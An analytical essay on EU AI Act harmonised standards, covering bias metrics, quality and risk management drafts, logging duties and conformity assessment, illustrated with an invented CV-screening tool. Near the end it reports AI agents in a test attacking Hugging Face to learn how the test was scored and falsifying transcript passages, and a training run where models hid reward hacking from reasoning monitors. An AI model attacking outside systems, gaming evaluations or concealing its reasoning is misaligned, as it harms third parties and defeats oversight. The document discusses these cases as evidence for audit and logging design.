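In *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age*, Burrows (2026), a former chair of the EEOC, defends that law. She argues that it is right to judge any hiring screen by whether the screen measures what the job requires. Both sides can accept the 0.4 and still disagree about whether an employer should have to answer for it. An auditor can't settle that disagreement by checking the calculation.

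### Choices inside the other technical steps

Bias is only the most visible area where standards involve value choices. Veale's *Value-Laden Areas for Standardisation in the AI Act* lists the decisions that a standards body would have to make under several articles of the Commission's original proposal. *Normative Challenges of Risk Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (Orwat, Bareis and colleagues, 2024) does something similar for the final Act.

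Choosing a bias measure means choosing which harms to count. Article 9 requires providers to identify risks to fundamental rights, and the rights the Commission had in mind range from human dignity to environmental protection. Veale asks whether a standard would cover all of these rights, only some, or let the provider decide which to check. He also distinguishes harms of allocation, such as losing a job, from harms of representation, such as stereotyping. If the CV tool wrote summaries that called men "driven" and women "supportive", a test of selection rates might not detect the stereotyping. Orwat and colleagues add harms that an individual applicant could not easily complain about, such as people avoiding a service because they don't know how it will judge them.

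Adding up different harms requires deciding how much each one counts. Suppose the provider could reduce bias by collecting data on applicants' ethnicity, but doing so would reduce their privacy. On an invented scale, collecting the data lowers the discrimination risk from 4 to 2 and raises the privacy risk from 1 to 3, so the unweighted total is 5 either way. If discrimination counts double, the total falls from 9 to 7 and the provider should collect the data. If privacy counts double, the total rises from 6 to 8 and it should not. The weights therefore determine whether the provider should collect the data, yet they may be recorded in a spreadsheet that nobody outside the company reads. Orwat and colleagues warn that a single number can look scientific while hiding judgements of this kind.

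They also doubt that rights should be measured on a scale. In their view, accepting that a certain percentage of people will suffer discrimination means accepting that those people don't have equal standing. This seems right about open contempt for a group, but it is harder to apply to prediction errors, because every way of choosing among 200 applicants makes some errors, and there would be just as many if nobody counted them.

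**Which groups to compare.** Veale notes that a bias test can stick to legal definitions of discrimination or look at people who belong to two groups at once. Suppose a tool selects 20 of 100 younger men, 30 of 100 older men, 30 of 100 younger women and 20 of 100 older women. It passes separate tests for sex and age because it selects 25% of men, women, younger applicants and older applicants. Yet it selects older women at two-thirds the rate of older men. Testing every combination also has a drawback, because small groups produce large gaps by chance.

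Veale points out that the proposal's article on data did not specify how rigorous the analysis of a dataset had to be, and that a standard could accept laboratory tests or require trials in real workplaces. Orwat and colleagues count sample size and the intensity of testing among the value choices, because the remaining risk depends on how thoroughly someone looked for it.

Orwat and colleagues argue that research on discrimination can explain why a gap between groups arises but not how large a gap to tolerate. In workplace safety, by contrast, regulators can use evidence about the dose at which a chemical begins to cause harm. Courts usually weigh one right against another or against the public interest, whereas a provider weighs applicants' rights against its own profits. Orwat and colleagues therefore want these decisions to go through democratic processes before anyone hands them to companies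 or standards bodies.

Veale points out that, given the presumption of conformity, leaving the choice of bias measure to providers is itself a value choice. Even a standard that favours no measure determines who chooses one.

### Requiring the provider to state its choice

Defenders of procedural standards can reasonably reply that a standard could require the provider to name its measure, the groups it compared and its tolerance, and to justify all three in writing, without the drafting committee having to agree on what fairness means. Davis and Schmidt (2025), in *Standardised bias*, found that the European and international documents then available on bias in AI avoided that question, and that the European standard, still in drafting, risked being either too vague to guide anyone or too rigid for the variety of AI systems. Requiring providers to state and justify their choices might avoid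 both problems.

The standard would be more useful if the provider had to choose the measure before running the test. Otherwise a company that saw the results for the original CV tool could report only PPV and FNR, on which the tool does well. The standard could also require the underlying figures instead of a conclusion about bias. If the provider reports p, PPV and FNR for each group, any reader can work out the false positive rate from Chouldechova's equation, and the selection rate is p × (1 − FNR)/PPV. A trade union that cares about the impact ratio and an employer that cares about PPV could then use the same three figures. These figures would still depend on the provider's definition of "qualified", so the standard would have to require the provider to report that too.

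But an assessor can verify only that a justification exists and matches the test. "We chose equal PPV because our customers need every interview to be worth their time" is a clear, honest reason, but a rejected applicant may think it a bad one. To reject it, the assessor would need a view about fairness, which the standard deliberately leaves out. Two providers could choose opposite measures, justify them equally well and both pass, even if one selects 50 men and 20 women and the other selects 20 of each.

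## What the standards fix and what they leave to the company

The European standards on quality management and risk management name neither a bias measure nor a largest acceptable gap for hiring tools, and the Commission never clearly asked for either. If the standards named either one, an assessor would not need a personal view about fairness.

### What the Commission asked for

The European Commission's current request to the standards bodies, *Commission Implementing Decision of 23.6.2025 on a standardisation request* (2025), replaced one from 2023. An annex allows specifications that are "technology-based, process-based or methodology-based". A technology-based specification might prescribe a type of encryption, while a process-based one prescribes steps such as identifying and recording risks. Where applicable, the standards must also contain "objectively verifiable criteria" and methods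 for testing.

The criteria are there to check compliance with the specification, whatever it is, even though that phrase sounds like a demand for numbers. As with the hybrid rule for the CV tool, an assessor can verify that a provider wrote down a limit, so a standard can satisfy the request without setting one itself.

Other passages are harder to reconcile with a purely procedural standard. The introductory part describes harmonised standards as "performance-based", which in product regulation usually means fixing the result and leaving the method open. A process-based standard does nearly the reverse. The annex also expects the standards to help ensure that high-risk systems pose no "unacceptable risks to important Union public interests", and it's hard to see how a standard could do that without some idea of which risks are unacceptable. The Commission did not resolve these tensions,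 which gave the drafters a lot of discretion.

In its request, the Commission comes closest to asking for figures in the passage on accuracy, by which it means how well a system performs the task its provider designed it for. Providers must "select, declare, and reliably measure" their accuracy metrics and levels. Where justified, the standards should also supply metrics and "suitably defined levels" for particular kinds of system. For the CV tool, that could mean a common set of test CVs and a minimum share of qualified applicants that the tool must find. The Commission asks for nothing similar on risk management, where the standards must cover every element of Article 9, which contains no figures.

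Numerical limits are also hard to set in a general standard, because the same text has to cover CV screening and credit assessment, and one limit on wrong decisions would hardly suit both. The Commission lets the standards bodies write specifications for particular sectors but doesn't oblige them to. It accepts that they can't consider every intended purpose, and asks them to provide at least a range of technical options that each manufacturer can assess for its own system.

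### The quality management standard

A *quality management system* is a company's documented policies, roles and procedures for meeting requirements consistently. The European standard for these systems, EN 18286, is the first AI Act standard to be published. CEN-CENELEC announced its publication in July 2026 in *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026). According to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*, it took effect as a harmonised standard on 14 October 2026.

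The wording quoted here comes from the October 2025 draft of CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial intelligence — Quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* (2025). That draft went to public enquiry, where national standards bodies comment and vote, and the drafters may have changed some of it before publication.

The draft defines quality as a "set of characteristics of an object that fulfils regulatory requirements", and a note explains that this means compliance with the AI Act. The drafters removed two ideas found in ISO's quality management standards. ISO's general vocabulary treats quality as a matter of degree, and under ISO 9001, the best-known of these standards, quality includes meeting customers' expectations. Adam Leon Smith remarks in *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence* that the draft's definition surprises people who don't know regulatory quality management.

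Under this definition of quality, a company can't defend the CV tool's six-point gap by pointing to satisfied employers. But the definition adds no requirement where the law leaves the choice to the provider. If Article 9 lets the provider judge a ten-point limit acceptable, a tool with a ten-point gap meets the definition as fully as one with a two-point gap.

In standards, "shall" marks a requirement, "should" a recommendation and "can" a possibility. Only the first binds a company that claims to follow the standard, so the choice of verb matters a good deal:

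| Subject in the October 2025 draft | Verb | Who decides the content |
|---|---|---|
| Written limits or other measures for accepting test results | shall | Provider |
| Reviewing the quality management system against measurable criteria | shall | Provider |
| Drawing on feedback from affected people after release | shall | Provider |
| Reporting serious incidents within 2, 10 or 15 days, depending on the type | shall | AI Act |
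| Consulting interested parties about fundamental rights | should consider | Provider |
| Finding and reducing environmental harm | should | Provider |
| Setting up a channel for staff to report concerns | can | Provider |

The reporting deadlines are almost the only figures in the draft, and they limit time, not harm.

Clause 8.4 contains the hybrid rule from the CV example. The provider must write test plans with "numerical limits, ranges or other suitable and verifiable measures" for accepting the results, and must keep evidence of what the tests found. The clause sets no limits itself and does not require a numerical measure, so a provider might argue that it was enough for a panel of recruiters to read a sample of rejected CVs and sign a finding that they saw nothing wrong.

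The clause covers *verification*, which checks whether the tool meets its specification, and *validation*, which checks whether meeting that specification is adequate for the tool's purpose. For the CV tool, verification would confirm that the gap is below ten points, and validation would be the time to ask whether a ten-point limit is good enough for hiring. The provider carries out both checks. The clause on validation refers only to "other suitable measures" and omits "verifiable". This may be an accident of drafting, but the check closest to the value question has the looser wording.

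Under another clause, the provider must write requirements for each system that are unambiguous and "not in conflict with each other". By Chouldechova's equation, a provider that promised both equal PPV and equal error rates would usually break this rule if the two groups had different base rates. It would have to drop one promise or allow some tolerance, and the clause does not specify which measure to keep.

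### How a limit affects what outsiders hear

After release, the provider must monitor the tool and, where applicable, define what counts as a breach of its quality objectives. The definition can include "tolerances or threshold ranges within which exceeding a threshold is considered acceptable", so the provider may decide both the limit and how far the tool can exceed it.

Suppose the provider limits the gap to five points but counts only three consecutive months above seven as a breach. If the gap rises to six and stays there, there is no breach and so presumably no *nonconformity*, the draft's term for an unmet requirement. The provider then has nothing to correct and no reason to inform the employers that use the tool or the market surveillance authority, the national body that polices products on sale. If it had counted any month above five as a breach, the same gap would have required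 it to correct the problem and notify whichever of them was relevant.

Breaking the law is a nonconformity whatever the provider's file contains. The draft also treats a breach of legal duties that protect fundamental rights as a serious incident, so the provider would have 15 days to report unlawful discrimination by the CV tool. But somebody first has to conclude that a six-point gap is unlawful.

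The standard gives applicants little say before the CV tool is released. The provider "should consider" consulting interested parties about fundamental rights when it plans the system and again when it validates it. In an example under the validation clause, about software for recruiting or managing workers, the drafters write that "it is essential to consult workers and workers' representatives". Examples are not binding, so the provider could skip this consultation and still follow the standard. One explanation is that the Act's article on quality management contains no duty to consult, and a harmonised standard is meant to add detail to the law without adding requirements.

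Annex A, which is guidance, recommends consulting from the inception stage, with a focus on disadvantaged groups, and lists "defining risk acceptability criteria" among the possible purposes. A provider that followed this advice could ask a trade union, before building anything, what gap it would tolerate. The binding text only requires the provider to consider whether affected people need to be involved, and to draw on their feedback once the tool is in use.

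The provider must also write its quality management documentation "for an audience of auditors" and keep it available to authorities and *notified bodies*, the outside assessors that member states designate. This fits Michael Power's description of companies making themselves auditable. The draft does not require the provider to show the documentation to applicants.

### What following EN 18286 proves

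Each harmonised standard has an annex that matches its clauses to the law. In the October 2025 draft, this is Annex ZA, which sets the extent of the presumption of conformity. The drafters claimed that the standard covers most of Article 17, on quality management, and of Article 72, on monitoring after release, as well as the opening sentence of Article 11, on technical documentation. They did not claim that it covers Article 17(2), on fitting the quality management system to the provider's size.

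Article 17 requires the quality management system to include the risk management system from Article 9. For that item, Annex ZA adds the condition that the provider uses a risk management system "compliant with Article 9". The condition is there because the Commission's request forbids a standard to claim legal coverage for a clause that only refers to another standard.

If the published version kept this table, a company that follows EN 18286 is presumed to have a proper quality management system that includes test procedures, but its limits are not presumed to be acceptable. An authority that thought a ten-point limit too lax for a hiring tool could still challenge the provider under Article 9 without first rebutting a presumption based on EN 18286. The standard is therefore less dangerous than critics of neutral standards might fear, but also less useful to a provider that wants to know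 whether its tool is lawful.

### Risk criteria without risk levels

The quality management draft refers providers to prEN 18228, a draft European standard for risk management, which they can use "in whole or in part". The German public enquiry ran until 11 November 2026, according to *AI Risk Management* (2026), a listing by the German standards body DIN.

*Risk acceptability criteria* are the limits a provider sets for deciding whether it may accept the risk left after its safeguards. The scope of the May 2026 draft, CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026), obliges providers to establish "objective criteria for risk acceptability" but "does not specify acceptable risk levels". The rest of the document is organised around those criteria:

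1. The provider's management adopts a policy for establishing the criteria.
2. Under clause 4.4, the provider sets criteria for individual residual risks, with a process for updating them, and separate criteria for the overall residual risk.
3. It identifies and estimates the risks and compares them with the criteria.
4. It applies safeguards in an order of priority and evaluates each risk that remains.
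5. It evaluates the remaining risks together.

The separate criteria for overall risk are a safeguard, because a provider that looked only at individual risks would miss how they add up. For example, the CV tool might wrongly reject 2% of qualified applicants because it can't read their file format, 3% because it misreads career breaks and 4% because it doesn't recognise foreign degrees. Each figure is within a 5% limit, but if no applicant falls into two of these groups, the tool wrongly rejects 9% of qualified people. The provider still decides whether 9% is too much.

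A ten-point limit is objective in the sense that assessors can verify it, but that doesn't make ten the right number. The drafters define objective evidence as "data supporting the existence or verity of something", and Annex D covers using such evidence to establish the criteria. Data could show how large a gap other hiring tools have, how many applicants complained or how many lost an interview, but as Orwat and colleagues argued, it couldn't show how much of this to tolerate.

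Evidence about competitors may still constrain a provider. The draft requires providers to take account of the *state of the art*, which covers what is "currently and generally accepted as good practice". If four rival tools have gaps of two to four points, a provider with a gap of nine will struggle to call it good practice, and an authority could object without a theory of fairness. Such comparisons would tighten limits over time in a competitive market where somebody publishes the figures, but not if every tool had a gap of nine.

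Annex C is devoted to fundamental rights, covering how their protection varies and how to establish criteria for interfering with them. Both Annex C and Annex D are "informative": they offer guidance but impose no requirements. The drafters therefore addressed the hardest question, how much interference with a right is acceptable, at most in text that a provider may ignore.

The sentence about levels comes almost word for word from ISO's *Medical devices* (2019), the risk management standard ISO 14971, with "providers" in place of "manufacturers". Device makers have followed it for years, so it can clearly work, but their situation is easier. As with cots, people mostly agree on what counts as harm, and the patient who bears the risk usually gets the benefit. With the CV tool, the employer saves time and the applicants bear the risk. StandICT.eu, a project that tracks standards work, notes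 that many methods exist for defining acceptable residual risk to health and safety, but that methods are lacking for other kinds of risk.

The ISO comparison also shows that the same sentence in a standard can lead to strict limits in one industry and lax ones in another, depending on what assessors challenge and what courts and buyers expect. Finding out whether AI providers are setting strict or lax limits would require collecting the criteria from their risk management files, which companies don't normally publish, and learning which criteria an assessor or authority rejected.

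If the Commission later cites prEN 18228 for Article 9, lawyers will probably argue about that sentence. An authority could say that a standard that openly leaves out acceptable risk levels can't create a presumption that any particular level is acceptable, since Article 40 protects a provider only to the extent that the standard covers the requirement. The provider could answer that Article 9 requires only that the risk "is judged to be acceptable", and that the standard covers how to judge. The authority's reading fits the Act's purpose better, but the text allows both.

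### Bias that the company does not want

A separate draft, prEN 18283, deals with bias. The quality management draft describes it as a building block for the standard on datasets, which refers to it as a means of meeting the Act's duties to look for biases and correct them. According to StandICT.eu's *AI Concepts, measures and requirements for managing bias in AI systems*, prEN 18283 covers the assessment and treatment of bias from data or algorithm design choices. This includes bias "unwanted by the AI Provider and AI Deployer", measured against what the two companies specified for the system.

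This wording makes the company's wishes part of the definition. If an employer wants people with unbroken careers and the provider's specification lists that as a requirement, the tool will select fewer women, because more women take career breaks. Neither company finds this result unwanted in the ordinary sense, since the tool is doing what they specified, and the wording doesn't mention the applicants who do find it unwanted.

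A defender can point out that the scope "includes" such bias but isn't limited to it, and that the same sentence places it "in the context of the AI Act". The duty in Article 10 to look for discriminatory biases applies whether or not anyone wanted them. The phrase also has a technical reason. Every selection tool is statistically biased, because it favours some applicants over others, and engineers need a way to separate the preferences they intended from the ones they didn't. But that makes the specification, which two companies write, the most important document.

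### Why the committee did not adopt an international standard

The committee could have saved time by adopting ISO/IEC 42001, a 2023 international standard for managing AI within an organisation. Smith reports that in May 2024 the AI Office, the Commission's unit for AI, indicated that the standard did not fully match the final Act. The Commission's request allows harmonised standards to build on international ones only if those are compatible with the Act's definitions, objectives and requirements, and with the EU's values.

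Under ISO/IEC 42001, an organisation manages AI in line with its own objectives, and the risks it considers include risks to itself. According to its drafters, prEN 18228 is for managing risks to the health, safety and rights of other people, not risks that organisations face. Smith adds that a harmonised standard may not leave arbitrary decisions to the provider, such as which controls to pick from a list, which companies decide for themselves under ISO/IEC 42001. Every provider that follows EN 18286 therefore needs test plans and an incident process. It is a little strange that the choice of whether to have a control counts as arbitrary when the choice of the limit it enforces does not.

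Several clauses of the 2025 draft are modified versions of clauses in ISO/IEC 42001. An annex maps the two documents to each other and shows no ISO/IEC 42001 counterpart for the draft's strategy for regulatory compliance. A company that holds an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate has done part of the work, but the certificate gives it no presumption of conformity.

Two other well-known documents also leave the result open. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published its AI Risk Management Framework in 2023 as voluntary guidance on governing, mapping, measuring and managing risk. The framework lets each organisation decide how much risk to tolerate within applicable law, but advises stopping development where severe harm is already occurring. IEEE 7000, a 2021 standard from an association of engineers, focuses most on values. It has project teams ask stakeholders what they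 care about, rank the answers and turn them into design requirements.

IEEE 7000 would require the organisation to consult applicants or their representatives at the stage where the European draft only recommends it. But the organisation ranks the values, so it could record that applicants cared most about equal interview rates, rank that below speed, and still have followed the process.

### Who should fit the limit to the context

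The best reason for standards not to set limits on risk is that a sensible limit depends on what a system does and whom it affects. *Risk, reasonableness and residual harm under the EU AI Act* links the Act's idea of acceptable residual risk to proportionality and to a test from safety regulation, that risk should be "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP). Under ALARP, a company must adopt a safeguard unless its cost is grossly out of proportion to the risk it removes. The article argues that duties should grow with the severity and uncertainty of the risk.

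The Commission's original proposal for the AI Act required providers to reduce risks "as far as possible", taking the state of the art into account. Fraser and Bello y Villarino (2023) judged this test unworkable, especially on a narrow reading, and thought it would produce neither proportionate burdens nor trustworthy AI. They preferred the European Parliament's amendments, which introduced reasonableness and cost-benefit analysis and were more open about the value judgements involved.

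An invented example shows the difficulty. Say that 100,000 women a year apply through the CV tool, that the gap is six points, and that the provider can narrow it by raising the women's selection rate:

| Measure | Cost | Gap afterwards | Extra interviews for women in the first year | Cost per interview |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remove the career-break variable | €30,000 | 3 points | 3,000 | €10 |
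| Collect better training data | €400,000 | 2 points | 1,000 | €400 |
| Have staff recheck every borderline CV | €3 million | 1.5 points | 500 | €6,000 |

Under "as far as possible", the provider would have to take all three measures and then look for a fourth. Under a reasonableness test, the provider could stop earlier, certainly before the recheck and perhaps before the new data. But whether €400 is a reasonable price for an interview depends on what the interview is worth to a woman who would otherwise not get one. The provider is badly placed to judge whether the price is reasonable, because it pays the €400 and she gets most of the benefit.

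The final Article 9 requires providers to reduce risk as far as is "technically feasible", which is close to the wording that Fraser and Bello y Villarino attacked. But it then requires the remaining risk to be acceptable, which leaves room for the reasonableness they wanted. Their point about openness also applies to the drafts, where a phrase like "objective criteria" makes a limit sound like something a provider discovers rather than chooses. A standard could instead require the provider to record who benefits from the tool, who bears the risk and what weight it gave to each, so that critics would know which judgement to challenge.

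Even if limits should vary with context, the provider need not be the one to choose them. Britain's Health and Safety Executive, which applies ALARP to workplaces, also suggests an upper limit. It generally treats a worker's risk of death above about 1 in 1,000 a year as unacceptable, and companies argue about cost only below that level. A European standard for hiring tools could similarly set a maximum gap and require providers to justify any gap larger than the smallest achievable. The Commission's request allows for such a standard because it permits specifications for particular sectors. The committee would then have to agree on the maximum, a decision its general standards avoid.

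## Logging requirements and what a log can prove

A committee that can't agree on the largest acceptable gap in interview rates can probably still agree that the CV tool should record what it does in a *log*, a file to which software automatically adds an entry when certain events happen. An employers' federation and a trade union might both want logs, and neither has to define a fair rejection first. The federation might want them because they help employers defend themselves in court, and the union because they could help a rejected applicant to sue. AESIA (2025), Spain's AI supervisor, lists support in litigation among the benefits of good records.

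The logging duty probably comes closer than any other duty in the AI Act to the agreements Sunstein described, but someone still has to choose which events to record.

### What the AI Act requires

According to the European Commission's *Article 12*, the official online text, a high-risk system must be technically able to record events automatically throughout its life. The recorded events must be relevant to three purposes:

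- identifying situations in which the system may endanger health, safety or fundamental rights, or in which someone has substantially modified it
- helping the provider monitor the system after release
- helping the deployer monitor it in use

Article 12 sets a design requirement, while Article 19 requires providers and Article 26(6) requires deployers to keep the logs under their control. They must keep them for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other law, especially data protection law, provides otherwise. Banks and other regulated financial firms keep the logs with the records that financial law already requires. If the employer runs the CV tool on its own servers, the employer holds the logs, and the provider may depend on the employer for the data needed to monitor the product.

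Article 12 is much more specific about *remote biometric identification*, which means identifying people, usually at a distance and without their active participation, by comparing their faces or other biometric data with a database. For these systems the log must contain at least the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input data that led to a match, and the identity of the people who verified the result. The last item supports another rule in the Act, that nobody may act on a match until two competent people have separately confirmed it. The Act allows exceptions to this rule for policing and border control, but where the rule applies, an assessor can check whether the log names two people.

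This list requires the system to record input data that led to a match, but doesn't mention input data that led to none. An auditor could therefore examine the people the system flagged but not those it missed. That protects the privacy of passers-by, but makes it hard to measure how often the system fails to flag someone it should have.

The provider of the CV tool decides which events are relevant. A fixed list is easier to write for biometric systems because they all compare a person with a database, whereas a CV tool and an insulin pump have little in common. Those differences explain why there is no single list for every high-risk system, but not why there is none for hiring tools, which mostly take in a CV, produce a score and pass it to a recruiter.

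AESIA's non-binding guide shows how a provider might choose what to log. The provider goes through the safeguards in its risk management file, decides whether each one needs a record as evidence, and documents the decision. In a worked example about software for promoting employees, the suggested record contains the time of each action, the user responsible, the candidate's profile and scores, and the final decision with its justification. It also contains alerts about discriminatory patterns, "such as frequent promotion of candidates of a certain gender". Article 9 gives no number for how frequent is too frequent, so somebody has to set one in the logging software before it can send that alert.

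### How the draft standards handle the choice

Two standards will supply the detail. In *Two standards, one architecture*, Smith (2026) explains that the international standard, ISO/IEC 24970, contains the technical groundwork, while the European standard, prEN 18229-1, links this to the Act and contains the annex needed for a presumption of conformity. In June 2026, the international standard had reached its final draft and the European one was at public enquiry.

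The enquiry draft of the international standard, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), makes risk the main reason for logging. Providers "shall" choose which events to log based on risk, considering the most effective and efficient way to manage it. They must also "explain and justify" their criteria in the technical documentation. As with the choice of a bias measure, an assessor can more easily verify that the justification exists than judge whether it is good.

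A provider that never identified career breaks as a risk would have no reason under this rule to log how the tool treats them. The drafters saw part of the problem, writing in the introduction that developers "cannot fully know what is important to log until the system is running". CEN-CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), the European draft, includes a clause on continually reassessing which events to log. It also groups events by the purposes in Article 12 and has separate clauses for biometric systems.

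VDE's *EU AI Act* (2025), a German engineering association's summary of both drafts, describes other parts of the international text. Ordinary operation, automated monitoring or human intervention can trigger logging, and the automated triggers include the detection of unwanted bias. Logs must record details of errors and the system's response, along with timestamps and, where privacy permits, user identities.

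The drafts set firmer requirements for how a log is kept than for what it records, and people who disagree about fairness have little reason to disagree about how it is kept. Under the international draft, organisations must identify their requirements for confidentiality and for integrity, meaning that nobody has improperly changed the record. They must also document their retention policies and specify what happens if the log runs out of memory. According to VDE, a governance scheme determines who can read, write or delete entries, and third parties get access only if they can guarantee secure storage and later deletion.

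### One entry from the CV tool

The log entry below is invented. It contains the possible components listed in the international draft, such as a time, a source, an event type and the data itself, plus a few fields a hiring tool would need.

| Field | Content |
|---|---|
| Entry number | 58113 |
| Time of scoring | 14 March 2028, 09:42:07 UTC |
| Source | Ranking model, version 3.2.1 |
| Event type | Human override |
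| Vacancy and applicant | V-209, applicant code 7F3K |
| Input | Fingerprint of the CV file: a91c |
| Output | Score 0.64, cut-off 0.60, recommendation "interview" |
| Human action | Account R-07 opened the file at 10:15:02 and chose "reject" at 10:15:21 |
| Reason given | "Experience not recent" |
| Previous entry | Fingerprint of entry 58112: 3bd0 |

A *fingerprint* is a short code that software calculates from a file. Any change to the file will almost certainly produce a different code. Each log entry contains the fingerprint of the previous entry, so anyone who altered an entry would have to recalculate every later one to hide the change. Even then, an auditor with an older copy of the log would notice.

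From this entry, an auditor can establish that:

- version 3.2.1 scored the CV with a cut-off of 0.60, which the auditor can compare with the version and cut-off in the technical documentation
- the tool recommended an interview, and somebody using account R-07 rejected the applicant 33 minutes after the scoring
- that person chose "reject" 19 seconds after opening the file
- the CV in the employer's files is the one the tool scored, if the fingerprints match

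The auditor can't tell from the log entry whether the rejection was fair. "Experience not recent" is a sound reason if the job requires up-to-date knowledge of tax law, but it could also be a polite way of rejecting someone who took three years off to raise a child. The entry doesn't prove that the recruiter gave the real reason, that the owner of account R-07 was the person using it, or that a score of 0.64 has anything to do with ability.

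Many log entries together are more useful than one. If the employer can link them to applicants' sex, an auditor can calculate men's and women's selection rates for both the tool's recommendations and the final decisions. Suppose the tool recommends 20% of men and 14% of women, and recruiters' overrides lower the women's rate to 11% without changing the men's. The overrides widen the gap from six percentage points to nine, so neither the provider nor the employer could easily blame the whole gap on the other. The auditor still can't calculate the false negative rate from the log.

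### Evidence on records as evidence

In *Governance-as-Code*, Paul and Nandy (2026) tested how far a computer can check compliance with the Act's technical duties. They turned Articles 9 to 15 and some related duties into 43 pass-or-fail criteria. Seven concern logging, including whether entries are complete, whether anyone could tamper with them unnoticed, and whether the company keeps them and can export them. Paul and Nandy then applied the criteria to two company systems, a high-risk advisory chatbot and a marketing text generator, and compared the results with a manual audit by lawyers and engineers.

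The automated checks found all eight problems the auditors had found in the chatbot and all four in the text generator. Checking the chatbot took 18 hours of work, compared with 72 for the auditors, and people spent 14 of the 18 hours reviewing failures the software had flagged.

Two of the chatbot's problems show why it matters which events a company logs. The company did not log the setting that controls how random each answer is, so two customers could ask the same question and get contradictory advice, with no record to explain the difference. The company also rebuilt the chatbot's document library every week without reassessing the system. Over three rebuilds, the rate of made-up answers on a fixed set of 500 questions rose from 3.2% to 7.1%. The software caught the first rebuild by comparing fingerprints of the library, before anyone had to judge whether the answers had got worse.

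Where the Act requires "appropriate" robustness, Paul and Nandy have the company declare a threshold:

threshold = max(floor, baseline − δ)

The baseline is the performance the provider claimed in its documentation, δ is the largest drop it will tolerate, and the floor comes from a published benchmark or, once one exists, a harmonised standard. If a provider claims its system resists 95% of attacks and tolerates a drop of five points, the threshold is 90%. If it tolerates a drop of 20 points and the floor is 85%, the threshold is 85% instead of 75%. This is the hybrid rule from the CV example with a minimum added. The floor is the only part the provider can't relax by changing its own figures. An assessor can see and contest all three numbers.

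The match with the auditors is decent evidence that many of these duties are verifiable, though it comes from only two systems. It is not evidence that customers were better off, and Paul and Nandy don't claim it is. They measured failures against their own reading of the Act, and they warn that passing means only that a system met the criteria somebody encoded. They left for later work how detailed the logs should be when a system can give different answers to the same question.

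Records can also help investigators reconstruct events nobody planned for. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was running in a cybersecurity test attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. For METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), two people from METR, which evaluates AI systems, and a researcher from another organisation spent six days at OpenAI. They relied mainly on more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged, and on about 1,300 transcripts of individual agents' actions and written reasoning. They used these to work out a timeline, estimated that about 700 agents had joined the attack, and concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the test was scored.

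Their account also shows the limits of a very large record. The datasets missed a small fraction of the relevant activity, and OpenAI could remove non-public information from the published text. There was far too much material for three people to read, so they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents they call "often-unreliable". About 7% of the transcripts they evaluated contained passages that the agents had falsified, always on a small scale.

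Falsified passages matter for the logging standards. The international draft allows the logging component to be inside or outside the AI system. Either may be fine for the CV tool, since it only ranks documents and an employee is more likely to falsify the log. A system that can run its own commands needs a log that it can't write to or edit.

The Decoder reports that, besides records, METR wants investigators to be able to interview staff and rerun the models in similar situations. An auditor of the CV tool could similarly resubmit the same CV without the career break and compare the scores.

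### When people punish what the record contains

METR's conclusion about motives depended on the agents' written reasoning. That reasoning is useful evidence only as long as models keep writing down what they are doing, and training can change that.

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a small training run, separate from any released model, that penalized the model's written reasoning (quoted in Cheng, 2026, *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*). Google looked at *reward hacking*, where a model gets a good score through a shortcut instead of doing the task properly. Terms associated with hacking became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while signs of hacking in the solutions rose by 26%. The share of hacks that the model failed to mention rose from 11.2% at the start of the run to 36.4% at the end. In a comparable run where the reasoning was hidden from the training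 process, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant, which suggests that the penalty caused the drop in mentions.

An auditor who counted admissions in the log would have concluded that the problem had shrunk by more than half, when it had probably grown. One small run can't show how often this happens, but something similar could easily happen with people. If an employer disciplines recruiters whose logged reasons mention career breaks, the recruiters will soon learn to write "not the best fit". Authorities and employers would do better to base penalties on evidence that the recruiter or model doesn't write, such as selection rates, and use the written reasons to find out what went wrong.

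### Privacy and cost

A log of the CV tool also contains personal data about rejected applicants. It records what each recruiter did, to the second, and a union that wanted logs to protect applicants may object if an employer uses them to measure how fast its members work. More logging is therefore not always better, even for someone who cares only about workers.

The usual reply is *data minimisation*, which means collecting and keeping no more personal data than the purpose requires. The sample entry contains codes instead of names and a fingerprint instead of the CV. The international draft provides for removing identifying details and requires companies to explain any limits they place on logging for privacy. But the sample entry also omits the applicant's sex. Unless the employer keeps that information and can link it to the code, nobody can calculate selection rates for men and women.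 A company could protect its applicants' privacy in good faith and make discrimination against them impossible to detect. Storing the link separately, with access only for bias tests, seems a reasonable compromise, though it also reduces privacy somewhat.

Deciding how long to keep logs involves the same trade-off. An applicant who learns after eight months that the employer interviewed few women might find that it deleted the log entries after the six-month minimum. The Act requires a period "appropriate to the intended purpose", so she could argue that employers should keep hiring logs until the time limit for discrimination claims has passed. The employer could answer that data protection law requires it to delete what it no longer needs.

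Cost is a weaker objection to logging for simple systems. ISO/IEC's drafters acknowledge that logging adds complexity and expense and can slow a system down. But 200,000 applications a year at two kilobytes each come to 400 megabytes, which fits on a cheap memory stick. Reading the log is more expensive than writing it. Human review took most of the hours in Paul and Nandy's automated audit, and METR estimates that its investigation used about $400,000 worth of AI processing, which it received for free. A national authority checking a hiring tool would need much less processing.

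## Conformity assessment: who checks and what the check covers

Logs and test reports are useful only if someone competent reads them. Before a high-risk system goes on sale, the AI Act requires a *conformity assessment*, a check that the system meets the Act's requirements. An outside body does this for some systems. For the CV tool, the provider does it alone, so the first outsider to read these records may be an official following up a complaint.

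### Who assesses which system

Under Article 43, the type of system determines who assesses it. The table follows the European Commission's *Article 43*, except for the last row, which covers a provision the European Union reworded in July 2026.

| System | Who assesses it |
|---|---|
| Biometric, where the provider has fully applied harmonised standards or common specifications | The provider or a notified body, as the provider prefers |
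| Biometric, in all other cases | A notified body |
| Other stand-alone systems, such as tools for hiring, education or credit | The provider |
| AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | Whoever the law on that product requires, often a notified body |

The biometric rows cover remote identification, emotion recognition and software that categorizes people by their biometric data. A market surveillance authority replaces the notified body if police, immigration or asylum authorities are going to use the system.

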